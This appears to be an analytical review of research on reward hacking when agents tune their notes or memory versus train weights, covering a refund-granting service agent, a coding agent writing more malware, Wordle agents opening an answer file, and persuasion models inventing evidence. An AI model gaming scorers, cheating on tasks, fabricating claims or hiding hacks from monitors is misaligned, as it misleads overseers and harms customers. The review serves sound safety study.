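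In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues let the memory build up from nothing. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct played the service agent for 100 rounds, each of which went like this:

1. A simulated customer describes a problem or asks about a policy.
2. The service agent reads the request and its memory, including each action's success rate, then chooses an action and writes a reply.
3. An evaluator, also a language model, gives a score and written feedback.
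4. The program adds the score and feedback to the agent's memory.

Every ten rounds, the researchers gave the agent ten test requests and counted its unsafe responses. The agent's safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. The researchers found in the logs that, between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to favour refunds whatever the customer had asked for.

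A success rate makes such a jump easy because it ignores the number of attempts. An action that got a high rating on its only attempt has a rate of 100%, higher than any action with a long, mixed record. A more cautious estimate, such as (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2), would give the same action 67%. The refund agent in this run had probably given refunds before, so this may not fully explain the jump.

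The experiment is a single run with ten test requests at each check, so each request moves the unsafe rate by ten percentage points. It's also unclear what the evaluator rewarded. The evaluator instructions that Shao and colleagues print describe a customer who wants a drone to do something it can't, and who gives a high score only if the agent lies about it. Those instructions don't match the complaints and policy questions that the simulated customer produces. If the evaluator in the refund run worked similarly, it rewarded dishonesty by design. The run would then show how quickly an agent learns from a bad scorer, but not how often ordinary customer ratings would have the same effect.

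### A coding agent that refused fewer harmful requests

Shao and colleagues also found that a memory can make an agent less safe without reward hacking. SE-Agent, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through 50 software bugs three times and drew strategies from its attempts. They then added SE-Agent's strategies and memories to the prompt and asked the model to write 160 pieces of malicious code.

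| | Refused | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Before, without memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| After, with memory | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| After, with a warning to treat the memory as reference only | 66.9% | 13.1% |

The model refused 159 of 160 requests without the memory and 87 with it. The memory came from repairing ordinary software, so it probably contained no advice about malware, and no scorer rewarded the model for writing malware. A score that measures only whether bugs get fixed does not reward the model for staying cautious, and the memory seems to have made the model less cautious.

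It's hard to say which part of the text was responsible. Before the memory was added, the system prompt was a single sentence telling the model it was a helpful coding assistant. The new prompt added an instruction to learn from successful engineering tasks, followed by the strategies and memories. Shao and colleagues don't report a run with unrelated text of the same length, so a long prompt about finishing coding tasks might have had much the same effect regardless of the lessons in it.

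Their test of a tuned workflow, which is part of the harness rather than the notes, suggests that an agent can become less cautious without any memory. A search program looked for the arrangement of calls to Qwen2.5-72B that solved the most programming problems, and the best one generated three answers and combined them. The refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the combining step could choose a detailed, harmful answer over a vague one.

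### Ten games of Wordle

Shao and colleagues relied on judges to decide what counted as unsafe. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoided this by planting hacks that a program can detect. In one experiment, agents played Wordle, a game of guessing a five-letter word from clues about earlier guesses. The agents could also browse a set of files, one of which contained the answer, and the program recorded a hack whenever an agent opened that file.

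Each model completed 20 runs of ten games in a row, and the agent kept its full memory of the earlier games in the run. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked, often only after several games with some wins and losses. Once a model had opened the file, it almost always did so again in later games. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 never opened it.

The delay before the first hack is weak evidence of learning. Suppose a model with no memory at all opened the file in 7% of games. By the tenth game, the share of runs with at least one hack would be

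$$1 - 0.93^{10} \approx 52\%.$$

The share would climb steadily from game to game, making it look as though the agent were gradually discovering the hack. The repeat rate is more informative, because if the games were independent, a model that had already hacked would be no more likely than usual to hack in the next game.

After the first hack, the agent knows that the file exists and where to look, which is a simpler explanation for repeated hacking than Roth and colleagues' description of it as "addictive". In one run, Gemini's reasoning includes the observation that the file had helped in the previous game and the possibility of using the same approach in the new one. Remembering where the answers are would make most shortcuts more attractive, with or without a score.

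Another experiment by Roth and colleagues supports this. They varied how hard the answer file was to find, from a location given in the system prompt to an encrypted file deep in a crowded directory. Models hacked less often as the file became harder to find. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 opened it in every run when the system prompt gave its location, and never at the harder levels. These are the two models that never hacked in ten games of Wordle, probably because they didn't think to look for the file, rather than because they refused to use it.

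For notes, this result is more worrying than the repeat rate. One line of text took two models from never hacking to hacking every time. If one agent found the file and recorded its location in a shared playbook, models that would never have found it could start using it at once. The comparison is imperfect because a model may take a location in its system prompt as permission to read the file, but might treat a line in its own memory differently.

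The rules are also vague on this point. The prompt invites the agent to use the files and doesn't forbid opening any of them, so an agent might open one out of curiosity. In single-game tests, explicit instructions not to cheat reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it, so at least some of the hacking doesn't come from misunderstanding the rules.

### What the models do without the memory

Four of the six experiments include a comparison without the history, though in three of them something else changed as well.

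| Experiment | Comparison without the history | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Essay editing (Pan and colleagues) | A copy of the judge scored each essay alone | Nothing |
| Checklist (McKee-Reid and colleagues) | 10,000 single attempts by GPT-4o mini | The model also received prompts to reflect and improve |
| 40 hand-built memories (Shao and colleagues) | The same models with no memory | The judge's question assumed a memory |
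| 100-round service run (Shao and colleagues) | None, apart from the agent's own earlier rounds | – |
| Coding agent (Shao and colleagues) | The same model before it had a memory | The later prompt also urged the model to learn from past successes |
| Ten games of Wordle (Roth and colleagues) | None for the ten-game runs | – |

Roth and colleagues show that models hack even without a long memory. In their single-game tests, hacking generally increased as the games got harder. In a benchmark of 11 games with hidden answers, where each run lasted only three games, GPT-5-Codex opened the answer file in 23.6% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1.8%. The ten-game memory may therefore mainly have made models hack more regularly, when they already had some tendency to do it.

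None of these experiments kept the history and scrambled the scores, so none separated the effect of the scores from the effect of the past actions. A model that reads about six past interactions might choose the refund because refunds scored well, or because it copies the many refunds in its record. If agents only copied past actions, a better scorer wouldn't help much until somebody removed the old actions from the memory. The hand-built cases suggest that agents respond to the scores, because each memory included failures as well as successes.

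### Warnings and supervisors

The simplest remedy that Shao and colleagues tried was telling the agent that its memories were only for reference and that it must decide independently. This reduced unsafe choices in the hand-built cases from 71.8% to 51.4% on average, and it recovered about a quarter of the refusals that the coding agent had lost. The warning is only one or two sentences long, but an agent that still makes unsafe choices in about half of these cases isn't fit to handle refunds.

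ANCHOR, the system by Shi and colleagues, uses a second language model to supervise a model while it trains its own weights, not to guard a stored memory. The model trains on problems it sets itself, using one of two existing methods, AZR or R-Zero. The supervisor reviews the problems, plans, reasoning, answers and results, and points out faults without giving solutions. Another step summarizes the supervisor's comments and adds them to the model's system prompt for the next round of training.

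After training, Shi and colleagues tested the models on 41 cases with misleading memories, similar to those of Shao and colleagues. The table shows the share of cases in which the model resisted the memory. The fixed prompt is a set of safety rules that did not change during training.

| Model | Before self-training | After | After, with a fixed prompt | After, with ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
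| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B (AZR) | 53.7 | 58.5 | 56.1 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (AZR) | 56.1 | 36.6 | 41.5 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B (AZR) | 58.5 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B (AZR) | 73.2 | 65.9 | 68.3 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3 4B (R-Zero) | 56.1 | 29.3 | 39.0 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3 8B (R-Zero) | 61.0 | 34.1 | 43.9 | 73.2 |

Self-training made five of the six models easier to mislead, and ANCHOR mostly reversed this. With ANCHOR, three models ended up more resistant than before training and three ended up less resistant. ANCHOR beat the fixed prompt on every model, but on three of them its lead was a single case, or 2.4 points. The convincing gains are on the two R-Zero models, which resisted six and twelve more cases with ANCHOR than with the fixed prompt. ANCHOR reduced ability only slightly. For the 8B model, the average coding score was 64.6 with ANCHOR and 65.5 without it, and the maths score was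 almost unchanged.

Some of the gain may come from overlap between the supervisor's instructions and the test. The supervisor is told to look for "unnecessary freebies" and excessive apologies that an agent offers because they pleased users before, which is close to what the service cases measure. The fixed prompt contains only a general warning against reward hacking, so it isn't a fair control for this more specific hint.

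Before any self-training, the models' resistance to misleading memories varied by subject. All six resisted every misleading memory about finance and 82% to 100% of those about medicine, but only 20% to 40% of those in customer service and between none and half of those in sales. The models seem to have firm habits against giving dangerous financial and medical advice, which a few high scores don't overturn, but weaker habits against giving away a shop's money or overselling a product. Shao and colleagues found much more frequent failures overall in larger models, but the two studies used different judges and somewhat different cases, so the difference may not mean that larger models are easier to mislead.

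All 41 cases include a memory, so the table can't show how often the models would have made the same choices without one. Shi and colleagues also didn't test the supervisor on an agent with fixed weights and a growing memory, which is what a shop would run. For such an agent, a review would be useful before the program stores an episode. In the 100-round service run, a supervisor that rejected the one unreasonable refund could have kept the refund's high rating out of the memory, provided it judged the refund by the shop's policy rather than the customer's score.

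## Are the risks the same as when weights are trained?

Some of the risks are the same, because an agent can exploit the same flaw in a scorer through tuned notes or trained weights. The exploits differ in how they develop, how easily a person can find and remove them, and how they spread. A model trained into one narrow bad habit may also start to misbehave in unrelated ways. This risk is well documented for weight training, but there is little evidence on it for notes.

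| | Tuning notes for a frozen model | Training weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size and number of updates | Few and large; one new line can affect every later answer | Many and small |
| Optimization against the scorer | Usually hundreds to thousands of attempts | Often tens of thousands of attempts |
| Behaviour it can produce | Whatever the frozen model can do when the text prompts it | Also skills and habits that are hard to put into words |
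| Reading and undoing a change | People can read the text, and deleting it restores the earlier behaviour | Nobody can read the change directly; undoing it takes a saved copy or more training |
| Spread to other models | Copy the text; useful advice carries over, and hacks probably do too | Copy the weights, or train another model on the outputs |
| Narrow hacking leading to broader misbehaviour | Possible with harmful examples in a prompt; apparently untested for tuned notes | Shown in several experiments |

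### How training exploits a flawed scorer

Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the classic demonstration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

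The same thing can happen when the scorer is a program. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out the conditions for it. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means training on scores from an automatic check.) Let $p$ be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then $p(1-q)$, assuming the verifier never rejects a correct one. If training raises $p$ from 50% to 60% and $q$ from 10% to 30%, the score rises by 10 points but correct answers fall from 45% to 42%. At any moment in training, the score rises while correctness falls if

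$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p > 0,$$

where a dot means the rate of change. The left side is the loss from accepted answers shifting towards hacks, and the middle is the gain from the verifier accepting more answers.

Moya and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which the model trains on its own attempts, so the more hacks there are among the accepted answers, the more they influence the next update. Other effects can outweigh this one, so hacking doesn't always grow. The analysis treats training as smooth and noise-free, which real training isn't.

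In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request and to name the features of the request that mattered. They built the task so that a program can compute the true score by checking every possible combination of features. They trained the model on a flawed score and recorded the true one alongside it.

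One flawed scorer checked only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision. If three features settle it, an answer that names only those three gets full marks on both the flawed score and the true score. Adding five irrelevant features leaves the flawed score unchanged, but the true score, which combines precision (3/8) and recall (1), drops to about 0.55.

Training led the model to pad its answers in this way. The flawed score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. When the researchers trained on the true score instead, it rose to 0.871 on average. Training on the flawed score did damage in all ten repeat runs, but the amount varied a lot and was clearly distinguishable from noise in only seven.

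Another flawed scorer checked only the final decision and soon gave every attempt full marks, so 137 of the 150 training steps taught the model nothing. Training-Free GRPO would probably stall in the same way, since it learns only from questions with both successes and failures. A language-model judge did no harm in this experiment, because its errors didn't change which explanations ranked higher.

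Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each scorer preferred the worse of two explanations. This test doesn't involve the model being trained, so a developer could probably use it before tuning notes too. But it requires examples of known quality, which the refund shop would have to label by hand.

Training can also produce exploits that a developer wouldn't think to test for. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) built *Gaia2*, a benchmark of assistant tasks on a simulated phone, and trained an agent with its verifier as the scorer. The verifier uses exact checks for details such as which email to answer, and a language-model judge for free text. On search tasks, which only require sending the user an answer, the agent learned to fill its message with increasingly complex code, and the judge mistakenly accepted the answers. Adding a general check on the style of the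 message stopped this.

### Few large steps or many small ones

In the experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, GRPO used 24,000 attempts on each benchmark, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. GEPA needed 79 to 737 attempts to reach its best prompt, not counting validation.

Fewer attempts don't necessarily mean a smaller effect on the score. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA, which optimizes prompts, raised the average score over six benchmarks by 9.62 points, while GRPO, which trains weights, raised it by 3.68. If the scorer had been flawed, GEPA could have exploited the flaw more than GRPO did, with a fraction of the attempts.

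The size of the steps matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model uses a certain hack in 0.1% of its attempts, and each training step raises the odds of the hack by 10%. After 100 steps, the model hacks in 93% of attempts. Now suppose an optimizer model writes the same hack into 0.1% of its rewrites. Over 100 rewrites, the hack has only about a 10% chance of ever appearing. But if it does appear and raises the score, the search will probably keep it, and the agent may use it in nearly every answer from then on.

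This suggests that note tuning is less likely than weight training to find a rare hack, but that a hack takes effect more suddenly once it is in the notes. The example assumes the optimizer model finds the hack by luck. If the model reads the scorer's error messages, it may work out the flaw after one attempt.

Nobody seems to have published a curve for notes like Gao, Schulman and Hilton's, with a flawed score and a trustworthy one measured at each stage of a search. The closest work is the essay experiment by Pan and colleagues, but it optimized a single essay over five rewrites, so it can't show when further tuning of an agent's notes starts to do harm.

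### Does the frozen model limit drift?

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* claims that the frozen model provides "built-in stability", comparable to the penalty in GRPO that keeps a model close to a reference model. If this were true, tuned notes would be safer than trained weights even with a bad scorer.

GRPO's penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The equivalent for notes would compare the model's answers under the new notes $N$ with its answers under the starting notes $N_0$:

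$$D = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(M_\theta(\cdot \mid x, N)\,\big\|\,M_\theta(\cdot \mid x, N_0)\big).$$

The team never measured whether the risks are the same. Scores rose steadily over the three updates to the notes while the agent made fewer tool calls, but that doesn't show what would happen after a hundred updates or with a flawed scorer.

GEPA's adversarial search is a stronger test because its goal was to find harmful text. It produced a trivia-filled prompt that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 76% to 10% on 30 AIME 2025 problems, with five attempts at each.

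These two accuracies are enough for a lower limit on $D$. Sorting answers into right and wrong throws information away, which can only make the divergence smaller. So, taking the measured accuracies at face value,

$$D \ge 0.10 \ln\frac{0.10}{0.76} + 0.90 \ln\frac{0.90}{0.24} \approx 0.99 \text{ nats}.$$

The same calculation for Training-Free GRPO's rise from 67.9% to 73.3% gives a lower limit of about 0.007. Both true values could be much larger, but the adversarial prompt's effect was clearly not small, even though the model was frozen.

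A KL penalty wouldn't necessarily have prevented it either. The penalty subtracts $\beta D$ from the score, where $\beta$ is a number the developer chooses. The adversarial prompt gained 0.66 in the inverted score, so a $\beta$ above about 0.67 would have outweighed the gain. With a smaller $\beta$, the result would depend on the true value of $D$. But the penalty at least lowers the score for drift, which freezing the weights doesn't do.

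The experiment is limited evidence about ordinary tuning because its search was designed to do harm, while a normal scorer rewards correct answers. Much of the drop in score also came from formatting, since the model mostly printed a placeholder instead of a number. It may still have solved many of the problems, so its mathematical ability may have changed much less than its score.

Training-Free GRPO also claims that the frozen model keeps the output coherent. But in ordinary tuning, the *DeepEdu-F* playbook grew so large that a small frozen model using it usually failed to give an extractable answer.

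Even an effective limit on drift would not ensure that the drift is toward correct answers rather than hacks. Moya and colleagues prove that no correction based only on the training record can guarantee fewer hacks without also losing correct answers. This includes KL penalties, because they use only the model and the verifier. For that guarantee, a developer needs some separate information about which accepted answers are correct.

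### What a note can make the model do

A note can only draw on what the frozen model can do, while training can build up a skill over thousands of attempts. With Qwen3 8B, GRPO outscored GEPA on only one of the six benchmarks, the AIME problems, by 38.00 to 32.00. That would fit the idea that some mathematical skill is hard to put into instructions, but the difference is only about nine correct answers out of 150.

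The same limit applies to hacks. The padding hack fits in one line ("name every feature of the request"), so a prompt optimizer could easily write it down. The code-filled messages in *Gaia2* would be harder to describe, and they emerged gradually during training. An optimizer model would need a successful example first, and might then copy it into the notes as a template.

A frozen model keeps its trained habits, such as refusing to write malware, but notes can weaken these habits without changing its weights. A memory of bug fixes apparently did this to a coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested.

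### Reading a change and undoing it

People can read an agent's notes, and tuned prompts described planted hacks more often than trained models mentioned them in their reasoning. The *Gaia2* exploit shows that a trained model's reasoning can omit a hack. In the example Froger and colleagues print, the agent reasons about counting calendar events and never mentions that its message will contain code instead of an answer.

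A result from Moya and colleagues helps explain why reading matters. The whole training record, including every prompt, answer, score and gradient, can be identical whether every accepted answer is correct or some are hacks, so no monitor can tell the two cases apart from the record alone.

The proof is about weight training, but the same reasoning should apply to a log of attempts and scores from a search for better notes. A person who reads the notes can add information that isn't in the log, such as the fact that a citation line doesn't make a refund decision correct.

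Deleting the notes restores the frozen model's earlier behaviour exactly, at least for new tasks. It doesn't reverse refunds the agent has already paid or remove copies of the notes from other agents. A developer who has trained the weights can go back to a saved copy, but loses everything useful the model has learned since. Notes allow smaller repairs, such as deleting one line, although Biddulph and Carroll found in their sanitizing experiments that leftover fragments can still cause some hacking.

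### Copying notes to another model

Notes are easy to move between models, and some of their benefits move with them. The average gain of 9.00 points that GPT-4.1 Mini got from prompts tuned on Qwen3 8B hides large differences between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 Mini, seed prompt | With prompts tuned on Qwen3 8B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.00 | 65.67 | +27.67 |
| PUPA | 78.57 | 90.05 | +11.48 |
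| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 46.33 | 54.67 | +8.34 |
| AIME 2025 | 49.33 | 52.67 | +3.34 |
| IFBench | 47.79 | 49.83 | +2.04 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.20 | 59.31 | +1.11 |

HotpotQA accounts for about half of the total, and without it the average gain is 5.26 points. The advice that carried over best was about how to search for missing documents, which any model with the same search tool can use.

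Hacks probably carry over too, but this is an inference, because Agrawal and colleagues transferred only prompts tuned for good performance and tested the adversarial prompt on just one model. A hack should transfer if the new agent faces the same scorer and its model can follow the instruction. "Always add a citation line" meets both conditions in the refund shop, whichever model the shop uses. A hack that depends on one model's quirks, as the trivia prompt may, is less likely to transfer.

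In the answer-file experiment by Roth and colleagues, the same line of text made two different models hack in every run. This is some direct evidence, though the line came from the researchers and not from another model's notes.

Trained habits can also spread. A developer can run the same weights elsewhere or train a second model on the first one's outputs. Either way, someone has to deploy or train a model, while an agent can read a shared playbook as soon as another agent has edited it.

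### From narrow hacking to broader misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code when users asked for programming help. The model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, found a similar effect from reward hacking. A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning also misbehaved outside those tasks.

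Further training on good behaviour can hide this problem instead of removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest chat. The models could then pass the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues related to code.

Mixing the two kinds of data had the same effect. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to at most 0.4% of the standard questions, even when 90% of its fine-tuning data was insecure code. The researchers then added a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. With only 20% insecure code in the data, the rate of misaligned answers rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

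This matters for notes because the prompt that set off the misbehaviour was a formatting rule, and prompt optimizers write many formatting rules. If a frozen model has a hidden problem of this kind, a harmless-looking line in the notes could trigger it. A developer who tested the model's safety without the notes would miss the problem, and the search wouldn't drop the line if it raised the score. This is an inference from models that researchers deliberately trained on bad data, and a commercial model may have no such problem.

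Notes might cause emergent misalignment even in a model that has no hidden problem. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin et al., 2025) found that prompts full of narrow harmful examples led models to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, so text alone can have this effect. But tuned notes are mostly short lessons, and a note about citation lines is much milder than dozens of harmful examples.

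No study appears to have put a reward hack into an agent's notes and then tested the agent for unrelated misbehaviour. The closest evidence is the coding agent whose memory made it refuse fewer malicious requests. Its memory probably contained no hacks, though, so the result shows a loss of caution rather than a reward hack leading to other misbehaviour.

Text in a prompt can also affect what training teaches. In *inoculation prompting*, developers add a line to the training prompt stating that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this case, so that the model doesn't learn to behave badly in general. Dubiński and colleagues found that this worked on standard tests, but that the line could later trigger misbehaviour. Sometimes a line with a similar form but the opposite meaning also triggered it. Training the model on its own outputs or including reasoning in the examples generally weakened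 the effect but did not eliminate it.

### Guidance that training overrides

Some developers train a model's weights while keeping a fixed set of instructions in its prompt. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested whether such instructions keep the model honest during training. The model plays the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and tries to persuade a juror played by another model. It may use only the evidence on record, and it is rewarded almost entirely for how far the juror's belief moves towards conviction.

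The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, for 100 steps. With a sceptical juror, the 4B model's average effect on the juror's belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and the 8B model's from 0.37 to 0.86. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Both models also invented more claims in tests on selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

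Wei and colleagues then added guidance to the prompt, defining 31 acceptable strategies and 11 unacceptable ones, such as fabricating evidence and threatening the juror. Before training, this reduced the number of unacceptable strategies per trial by 6.2% for the 4B model and 13.8% for the 8B model. During training the effect faded, and the models soon went back to the forbidden strategies. In their reasoning, the models identified which strategies the prompt ruled out, but they used them anyway.

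Changing the reward worked better. When the researchers subtracted 0.3 for each unacceptable strategy a judge found, the number of these strategies per trial fell by 56.7% for the 4B model and 55.3% for the 8B model after 200 steps, but the models improved much less at persuasion. Training the models to recognize fabricated claims made them nearly perfect at it but hardly changed how often they used unacceptable strategies.

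The same language model played the juror and the judge that counted unacceptable strategies, so the penalty results depend on a scorer that could have its own flaws. The experiment also used only small models and human-written guidance.

If an agent's weights are frozen, training can't weaken the effect of the guidance this way. The refund agent will respond to "never invent a policy" the same way next month as today, unless an optimizer model edits that line or adds others that work against it. But a reduction of 6.2% to 13.8% before any training is small, so a fixed rule in the notes may be a weak safeguard even if its effect never fades.
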